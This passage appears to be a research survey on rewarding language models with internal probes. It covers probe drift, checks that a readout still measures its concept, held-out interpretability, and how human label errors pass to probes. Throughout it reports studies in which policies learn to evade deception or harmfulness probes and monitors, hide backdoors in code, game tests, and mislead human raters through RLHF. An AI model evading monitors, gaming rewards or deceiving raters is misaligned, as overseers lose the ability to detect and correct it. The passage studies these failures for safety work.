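Yeung and Ramaswamy's correctness probe read a copy of the policy, and they updated that copy every round, so drift could have contributed to the probe's failure. In one run, though, writing style was enough to raise the readout. Prasad and colleagues combined a frozen reader with an easy honest option and saw no sign that the policy had learned to evade the probe. Cundy and Gleave also used a frozen reader, but some of their policies learned to tell the lies it missed.

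## Checking that a readout still measures its concept

A training run can end with an average readout near 1 because the policy became honest, because it learned to write text that the reader misjudges, or because its activations moved. The readout alone doesn't distinguish these outcomes, and neither does the accuracy that developers measured before training.

### Why accuracy before training is not enough

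Developers usually test a readout on answers from the original model. Suppose it returns 1 for every good answer and 5% of bad answers, and 0 for the other bad answers. Its AUC would be 0.975, which looks excellent.

The model then writes 32 answers to a question that is too hard for it, all of them bad. The chance that the reader rejects every one is 0.95³², or about 19%, so there is an 81% chance that at least one passes. If any pass, developers who keep the answer with the highest readout keep a bad answer that passed. Cutting the reader's error rate to 1% lowers the chance to 28%, but increasing the number of answers to 256 raises it to 92%. These figures assume that the reader's errors are independent. Answers to the same question tend to resemble each other, so some questions would produce many passing bad answers and others none.

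Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because the policy learns from the bad answers that pass. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal policy for this question would write such an answer 99.9% of the time, up from 5%, even though the reader's AUC on the original answers would still be 0.975.

### What each test can show

Developers can run several tests after training, and each has a blind spot.

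| Test | What a bad result reveals | What a good result can hide |
|---|---|---|
| New labels on the policy's own answers | Bad answers earn high readouts | Mistakes that the labelers share with the reader |
| Calibration on those answers | Readouts don't match the share of good answers | Rare failures within a good average |
| The same text read by the frozen and the trained network | Activations have moved | Text that misleads both networks |
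| A newly fitted probe | The concept is gone, or in a form this kind of probe can't use | A reward probe that has stopped working |
| A second reader never used in training | The two readers have come apart | Blind spots that both readers share |
| Changing the representation | Behavior doesn't follow the direction the probe reads | A direction that controls something related, such as tone |

New labels are the most direct evidence about the answers themselves. Labelers should look especially at the answers with the highest readouts, since training makes those more common. A small sample can miss bad answers. If 3% of the answers are bad, a random sample of 100 still has about a 5% chance of containing none of them.

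The same labels show whether the reader is calibrated. When Yeung and Ramaswamy rewarded a policy with a correctness probe, the average readout ended at 0.99 while 32% of the answers were right. A calibrated reader would have averaged 0.32. AUC can miss a gap like this because it depends only on the order of the readouts.

A probe can also get worse at the threshold developers use while its AUC barely changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested fixed probes before and after routine updates to two open-weight models. For a probe that detects high-stakes requests, AUC fell by a median of only 0.014. But with the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary requests, the share of high-stakes requests it caught fell by a median of nearly 12 percentage points.

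### One text, two networks

If the readout has risen, developers can find out how much of the rise comes from new text and how much from new activations. They run the policy's text through both the trained network and a frozen copy of the original, using the same probe:

total change = [frozen(new text) − frozen(old text)] + [trained(new text) − frozen(new text)]

Suppose the original model's answers have an average readout of 0.4, and the trained policy's answers average 0.9 when measured with the trained network and 0.7 when measured with the frozen copy. Then 0.3 of the 0.5 rise comes from changes in what the policy writes, and the other 0.2 comes from changes in how its network represents the text.

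In *RL-Obfuscation* (2025), Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for producing harmful text that a probe did not detect. They then ran identical text through the original and trained models, and about 30% of the evasion remained. Because the text was the same, that part came from changed activations, even though no gradient had passed through the probe.

Goodfire's transfer test compared the frozen copy and the trained network in a similar way and found almost no difference. Agreement between them rules out one kind of failure, but a sentence that produces a wrong readout in the frozen copy can also produce one in the trained network.

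### Fitting a new probe, with controls

When an old probe fails, training a new one can show whether the model still represents the concept. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found examples of both outcomes in small models. During ordinary further training, fixed probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps, but Dingeto recovered the information with a linear map and a constant shift, fitted to the old and new activations for the same unlabeled texts. A different training objective, which pulled activations toward a reconstruction of themselves, also lowered the accuracy of newly fitted probes, so in that case the information itself was lost.

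A new probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. With enough parameters and labels, it may learn the task by itself and reveal little about the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. Their real task was to identify each word's grammatical category from a language model's activations. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random category and used it wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as a verb. These labels have no basis in grammar, so a probe has to memorize them word by word. They defined

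selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Because the network could memorize almost any labels, its 0.1-point advantage on the real task is poor evidence that it extracted more information from the activations. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and hardly changed its accuracy on the real task.

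*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether random labels isolate what a probe learns by itself. Its method scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to examine a probe more closely, but it doesn't prove that the probe reads nothing from the model.

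Newer controls can target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would help the model recover an answer. Activations from earlier positions in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model. Developers could test the correctness probe that rewarded an orderly writing style by shuffling the labels among answers with equally orderly styles. If the real probe did no better than the control, style would explain its score.

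A simpler control is to compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the prompt's words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* fitted probes for harmful requests on prompts such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?", so alarming words appeared in both harmless and harmful prompts. The probes had AUCs of 0.88–0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On prompts from a different source, the probes' AUC advantage fell to 0.03–0.20. They also flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A policy rewarded for a low readout from such a probe might learn to use gentler words.

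### A second reader

Dingeto also tested scores from a reader trained together with the system it scores. One network described another model's activations in English, and a second network, the reader, tried to rebuild the activations from the description. Descriptions received higher scores when the rebuilt activations were closer to the originals. The activations came from template stories, so Dingeto knew which descriptions were true.

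In all five standard runs, the pair developed private codes, in which the describing network used false statements that its partner had learned to decode. Dingeto then had an independent network do the rebuilding. The share of coded statements that affected the result fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements continued to affect it. If the independent network had simply been worse at reading statements, the true ones would have lost their effect too.

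A second readout is less useful as a check if it fails when the first one does. In *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), Taufeeque and colleagues trained models to write Python functions while showing them the test that would grade the answer. The reward did not include a probe. The models learned to write code that did no more than pass the test. General deception probes had an AUC of about 0.99 before training and 0.38–0.66 afterward, whether or not they were refitted to the trained models. A probe fitted to examples of this kind of cheating still had an AUC of 1.00. The models had also become more likely to call such code acceptable, so they may have come to represent it as honest.

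The choice of examples therefore matters more than whether a probe is newly fitted. A developer who refitted only a general deception probe would have concluded that the models no longer represented the cheating as distinct. Refitting only the specialized probe would not have revealed that the general one had stopped working.

### Changing the representation

All the tests so far check for a correlation between a readout and a concept. To test whether behavior depends on what the probe reads, developers can steer the trained model along the probe's direction and have people or a program grade its answers. If steering toward "true" produces more true answers, the direction affects truthfulness in some way. As the Countdown experiment showed, developers should compare the steered model's answers with the unsteered model's, and not only with answers produced by steering in a random direction.

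If steering has no effect, the network may still use the concept in another layer or another form. An effect found in one context may also not hold in others. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that steering in the same direction could change a model's answers in opposite ways at different points in a conversation.

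### Do probes survive ordinary updates?

Several 2026 studies fitted probes to one model and tested them on a modified version of that model. They did not train the models against the probes, so their results show how much drift to expect when training doesn't reward it.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports the most reassuring results. It fitted probes to four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, one a chat model and the other a reasoning model trained to imitate a stronger model's output. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on the prompts from another source.

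Geometry explains why rotation lowers the AUC so little. If safe and unsafe prompts form two equal round clouds, a probe that is off by an angle θ keeps cos θ of the separation between them. At 30° it keeps 87%, which would lower an AUC of 0.90 to 0.87. At 60° the AUC would still be 0.74. The probes did better than this on the distilled models, keeping 88–98% of the separation. A probe's readout changes only when activations move along its weights, so some of the rotation may have been in directions that don't affect the readout.

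The thresholds transferred less well. On the distilled models, the probes flagged a larger share of harmless but alarming prompts, 38–68%. The study did not measure the models' behavior or intervene on their activations, and all its distilled models came from one training recipe.

Duan found much more damage in 2,520 tests. Storing a model's weights at lower precision reduced AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of cases. After fine-tuning, AUC fell that much in 43–54% of cases, and about 14% of the probes ended below 0.70. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes related to refusals.

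Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Duan read only the last token, at six fixed layers, and the failures clustered in particular combinations of probe and layer. The more reassuring study averaged eight tokens and chose the best layer for each probe. In a follow-up test, Duan fixed all 111 failing cases that needed repair by matching the new activations to the old ones, without using labels. It is still unclear whether this would work on a network whose reward had favored the drift.

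A probe trained on one model can even work on an unrelated model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each activation pattern by its angles to the patterns for a fixed set of example texts, which gives different networks a common set of coordinates. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their above-chance AUC, but results varied by task. For probes that predict the right answer to a two-choice question, average AUC stayed at about 0.96 on MMLU but fell from 0.89 to 0.73 on TruthfulQA. Transfer sometimes failed even when a probe fitted directly to the new model worked well.

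### Readouts that reverse within a conversation

A readout can also change meaning without training. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a factuality probe to Gemma 3 27B using yes-no questions. For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the false answer from its score for the true answer. A positive gap means the probe ranks the two correctly.

When the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave two examples, the gap became negative for new science questions. The probe might have been detecting which answer the model treated as the one to give, so they refitted it with opposite-day examples. They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The refitted probe still ranked general science questions correctly but ranked questions about chakras the wrong way round. The model's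 own accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to zero.

Science fiction stories had much less effect, so playing a role seems to matter more than reading about a subject. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, which suggests it may grow with model size.

A policy might exploit such reversals even against a frozen reader, as it might with the evil character that reversed Gemma's preference probe. A test on general science questions would not catch this, so the test questions need to cover the topics the policy writes about. Lampinen and colleagues did not train a policy to exploit the effect, and they used only a few conversations. They also measured activations after the answer had appeared, so they can't tell whether the reversed representation caused the wrong answers.

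### Holding interpretability back as a test set

A second reader works as a test only if developers keep it out of training, and people disagree about how much to hold back. In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz argued that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on how the model arrived at it or on any technique for analyzing that process. People use those techniques to detect misbehavior, and Mowshowitz, like Yudkowsky, expects training on their results to teach the model to defeat them.

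Goodfire drew criticism in February 2026 when it described its plan to use interpretability to control what models learn from each piece of training data. Critics feared that it would sell this method to the leading AI companies. One commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* objected that "we need interpretability tools to be our held-out test set for alignment". Nanda doubted that selling to those companies was Goodfire's main plan.

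As a compromise, Goodfire proposed training with some interpretability tools and testing with others. Training uses its tools constantly, so they must take little compute, while a test before release can be slow and take much more. The company would reserve its most flexible tools for testing, including activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations. It concedes that the proposal is hypothetical and that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent things, which limits how independent the tools can be of one another.

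Nanda similarly argues that interpretability provides many signals, which need not all fail at once. If linear probes fail, nonlinear probes or activation oracles may still work, and the failure of a probe for one concept may not affect probes for others. All training optimizes some proxy for good behavior, and he sees no basic reason to allow training on outputs but forbid training on internals. He also questions how much there is to protect, since he doesn't yet trust any lie detector for language models.

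Bronson Schoen, replying to Nanda, thinks this misses the point of a held-out detector. If developers train on outputs, they can still check the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and then its internals. If they train on the internals and the bad behavior disappears, the model may have hidden it, and they have no deeper level left to check. Schoen also expects companies to use any helpful technique until somebody shows that it hides misbehavior, and he thinks they should have to show beforehand that it doesn't. Nanda answered that such research would be easy to do and is a high priority, but that he would also want evidence that the technique had failed at its job or that the tools it broke were important.

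An example from Matt MacDermott, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (April 2026) discusses, shows what a held-out test is worth. Suppose only 10% of a developer's training methods produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a model can easily learn to beat it. If the developer trains on the test, every model passes and the chance of alignment stays at 10%. If the developer instead discards models that fail, the chance that a surviving model is aligned is

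0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

The same arithmetic applies to Nanda's argument about many signals. A second test with the same accuracy would raise the chance from 50% to 90% if its errors were independent of the first test's, but would leave it at 50% if it made exactly the same errors. The argument therefore depends on how often different tools fail together, as the deception probes in *The Obfuscation Atlas* did.

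*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* presents its results as evidence against a blanket ban on training against probes, since new linear probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty after training. But the new probes used the same labeled data as those used in training, so their success shows only that the information remained. Detection by an independent tool would be a stronger result.

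The April post favors training on some proxies and reserving others for testing. It cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide backdoors in code. One monitor saw only the code, and another also saw the model's reasoning. Reasoning helped the model evade the monitor when training used either one alone, but not when it used both. Varied signals can therefore make training safer, but each signal used in training is one fewer for the final test. A forum post from July 2026 likewise accepts training on internals if measures that fail in different ways remain available for validation.

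Many developers already hold back one signal by trying not to train on the chain of thought. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that companies avoid training it to "look nice", all else being equal. But a signal can degrade even if nobody trains on it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that rewarding only safe-looking outputs can make the reasoning look safe too, partly because safe-looking reasoning tends to lead to safe outputs and so is also reinforced.

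Developers can also train on a signal by mistake. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, technical errors exposed chains of thought to the oversight signal while Anthropic was training several Claude models, and one error went unnoticed for a long time. A developer that reserves a probe for testing would need to check that nothing in training depends on it.

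## When human labels are systematically wrong

An internal reward might be more accurate than human labelers by drawing on what the network knows. But researchers usually fit the reader, which extracts the concept from the network, to human labels, so it may learn the labelers' mistakes along with the concept. Labels collected after training reveal the reader's mistakes only if those labels are correct.

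### Mistakes that average out and mistakes that don't

Suppose three people label a statement as true or false, and each is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 97% of the time. If the mistakes come from a misconception that all three share, the majority is right only 90% of the time, and asking more people won't help.

A model learns from many similar examples. If raters mislabel a random tenth of them, about nine labels in ten still favor the right answer for every kind of question, so the right answer remains the model's best guess. If raters mislabel every question of one kind, the model learns the wrong answer for that kind, and more labels only make it more confident in that answer.

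*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites an early example with a simulated robot hand. People watching on video sometimes thought the hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behavior. The simulated labelers in the SOLiD experiments also err in one direction, because they usually prefer a convincing lie.

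*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) compared systematic and random label errors using science questions. One probe, the teacher, read only some of a network's activations and produced imperfect labels. A second probe, the student, read all the activations and learned from those labels. The student could reproduce the teacher's mistakes exactly, and it was hardly more accurate than the teacher. When the labels were equally accurate but had random mistakes, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

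### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model better at its task or only more convincing. The researchers trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages, using two different reward models, and another to write programs. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest of the benchmark's tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

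The team then paid 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The table compares their judgments of the models before and after training.

| Task | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
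| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The trained models became better at inventing evidence, such as statistics, and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. Their programs were harder to read, and wrong programs often passed every test the raters wrote.

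Other researchers have since found serious problems with the question-answering experiments. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR blog post by Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll, reports that the training code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passages, so they could only reward an answer for sounding right.

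Fluri and his colleagues reran the setting with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the human study. In the programming task, they found that the code had cut off about a third of the prompts.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a LessWrong version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team, who say that popular training software commonly cuts long texts short and that real raters don't have time to check long articles either. But the raters in the study could consult the passage, so the reward models had less information than the human raters they replaced.

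The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a reward can't distinguish a correct answer from a persuasive one, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens with a well-built reward model. The critics accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in production systems trained on user feedback.

### A reader that learns what people believe

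Wen, Zhong and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong outputs with a probe, but it did little better than guessing on their trained model. A similar probe had detected sabotaged programs from another model with an AUC of 0.993. The team had fitted their own probe to "yes" and "no" answers to the question "Are you a helpful AI?", so its failure doesn't show that a probe fitted to correct and incorrect answers would fail too.

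In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain how even a reader fitted to the right kind of question could go wrong. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond. One network predicts what a security camera will show after each possible plan, and the AI carries out plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The network must represent the tampering to predict the video, but a person watching the video can't see it.

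An obvious remedy is to train a reader to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the network's internal computation, using people's answers as labels. Christiano and colleagues describe two readers that this could produce. A "direct translator" converts what the network represents into human terms. For example, if the network represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video. If the AI has stolen the diamond and faked the video, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

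A truth probe can have the same problem. Suppose raters label 100 statements and get ten wrong, all because of a common misconception. A probe trained on these labels may learn to predict what a rater would believe instead of what is true.

| Reader | Matches with all 100 labels | Matches with the 90 correct labels | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth reader | 90 | 90 | 100 |
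| Belief reader | 100 | 90 | 90 |

Training on all 100 labels favors the belief reader. If the ten wrong labels are removed, the labels favor neither reader, and the outcome depends on which one is easier to learn. If the ten mistakes were random, the belief reader would have no advantage on new statements, because nobody could predict the raters' mistakes.

More labels from the same raters wouldn't expose the problem, because the belief reader would match those perfectly too. Freezing the network wouldn't help either, because the reader tracks the wrong concept before the policy's training begins. A policy rewarded by the belief reader would receive full reward for repeating the misconception, and for any new falsehood that raters would accept.

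Christiano and colleagues want methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject a method if they can describe one plausible situation where it fails. They don't claim that training usually produces a human simulator.

### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues studied how often a model really does copy its teacher's mistakes. In their main experiments, a weak model labels data for a stronger one, just as people may one day have to supervise systems that know more than they do. They measure

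performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is the accuracy the student would reach with correct labels.

In one of their tests, they fitted a linear probe to the activations of a frozen network, a method many internal rewards also use. The labels came from an old image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time, and the activations came from a stronger vision network. The probe was right 64.2% of the time, which is about 42% of the way from the classifier's accuracy to the 74.9% reached by a probe fitted to correct labels. A probe can therefore be more accurate than the labels it was fitted to, though this one was still well short of what correct labels would have given.

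On 22 language tasks, the largest student recovered about 25% of the gap when the smallest teacher supplied the labels. This rose to nearly 80% when the team also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the teacher's.

Reward modeling went much worse. On the comparison data for ChatGPT, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. First training the student to predict the text of the conversations, without preference labels, added 10–20 percentage points. Also stopping at the best point in training raised recovery to 30–40%, but finding that point required correct labels. The team did not train a policy against any of these reward models, so even the better ones might fail under optimization.

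*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyzes these limits mathematically. The teacher's accuracy and calibration matter most, and a student that trains for too long overfits to the teacher's mistakes.

Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human teachers. Their students had never learned to predict small models' errors, whereas language models learn from human text and may predict human errors very well. To test an extreme case, the team added the teacher's answer to each prompt, in the form "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" On average, students then recovered 0.2% of the performance gap, down from about 20%. With the extra reward for confidence, they recovered 4.6%, down from about 80%.

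Progress since then has been hard to interpret. In 2026, two Anthropic researchers spent a week improving earlier methods on a set of chat preferences, with a 4-billion-parameter student and a much smaller teacher. They recovered 23% of the gap, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*. Nine copies of Claude then recovered 97% in another five days. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the improvement vanished in production. The copies of Claude could also measure their progress on an evaluation server. That requires correct answers, which developers wouldn't have for questions that people get wrong.

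### Possible remedies

One approach is to fit the reader only to cases that people judge well and hope that it also works on harder ones. When Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles, the models improved on somewhat harder puzzles but did no better than before on the hardest ones. On language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well, though including harder examples in training generally helped.

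Canavan and colleagues cite earlier successes with this approach, including truth probes that carried over from simple statements to harder multiple-choice questions. Their own results were less encouraging. They fitted a probe to comparisons of numbers, but on political statements its outputs tracked political leaning more closely than accuracy, as did those of most of the label-free methods. A probe that reads truth and one that reads belief fit easy labels equally well, so such labels can't determine which one training produces. Combining easy labels with a search for consistent answers helped in some tests but not reliably.

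A simple probe might favor truth over human beliefs if the network doesn't already represent those beliefs, because a linear probe has too few weights to simulate a person's reasoning itself. But language models often do represent what people believe. For example, Farquhar and colleagues' probes learned to predict the opinion of a character in the prompt.

A preference for simple readers could even favor the wrong one. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reviews proposed solutions to the diamond problem, considers cases where the human simulator is much simpler than the direct translator. One proposal was to reward readers whose answers vary with the network's internal state, but a reader could earn that reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video.

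Methods that use no human labels remove the direct pressure to copy raters. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports that one such method, Internal Coherence Maximization, reached 80% accuracy on a task where people scored 60%. But these methods can settle on any belief that is consistent and prominent in the network.

Developers can use a few careful labels to choose between the readers, provided the labels cover statements on which the readers disagree. In the example with 100 statements, the two readers disagree on one statement in ten, so 20 careful labels on random statements have a 12% chance of missing every disagreement. Developers could instead fit several candidate readers and pay experts to label the statements on which those readers disagree.

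Fine-tuning a network on imperfect labels may still make the correct answers easier for a probe to read. On a group of language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that a linear probe fitted to correct labels was 72% accurate on the original network and 78% accurate when they first fine-tuned the network on a weak model's labels.

Careful labeling only helps where someone can find out the truth. Christiano and colleagues suggest asking a trusted person to secretly tamper with the diamond's security and then label the result. These labels are correct even in cases that fool other people, but a reader could still fit them by simulating a very thorough human investigator. That reader would fail if the AI's tampering relied on physics that no human understands.

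Lang and Forré propose keeping the flawed feedback and reinterpreting it. If a rater praises the robot hand because they think it has grasped the ball, the praise should count toward grasping the ball, and not toward holding the hand in front of it. Their model treats a rater's score as

score = Σ (how strongly the rater believes a feature is present) × (how much the rater values it)

If developers know what the rater believes, and those beliefs vary enough across cases, they can work out the rater's values and apply them to what really happened. The work is theoretical, and real beliefs are hard to specify, so Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to help represent them. Reading the rater's beliefs from a model's internal representations could then be useful, as long as developers don't treat those beliefs as facts.

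### When the network shares the mistake

All these remedies assume that the network represents the truth somewhere. But a language model learns its concepts from text people wrote, so its concept of truth or wellbeing may include their common errors. If it does, an internal reward would fail on the same questions as human labels. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that simple label-free methods may fail in real applications "where some consistent and salient human beliefs are wrong".

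Comparing human labels with the network's judgments could make their shared errors hard to notice. Suppose raters are wrong on ten statements in 100, and the network is wrong on six of those ten and right on the rest. They disagree on only four statements, and the network is right about all four. Researchers who investigated only the disagreements would conclude that the network is always right when it contradicts people, and would miss the six shared errors.

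How much human error a network inherits probably depends on what it was trained to predict. The network that guards the diamond has to predict camera images, so it needs to represent tampering whether or not people know about it. Similarly, representing the truth helps a text model predict any test results or measurements in its data. For well-known misconceptions, the text usually includes both the error and corrections. But if nobody has noticed an error, representing the truth does little to help the model predict text, and for a concept like wellbeing there may be no measurement that could correct the error.

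This is difficult to test, because people also supply the answers used to grade a model. One could train a model only on text from before people discovered some widespread error, then check whether any reader fitted to that model gives the answer people later accepted.
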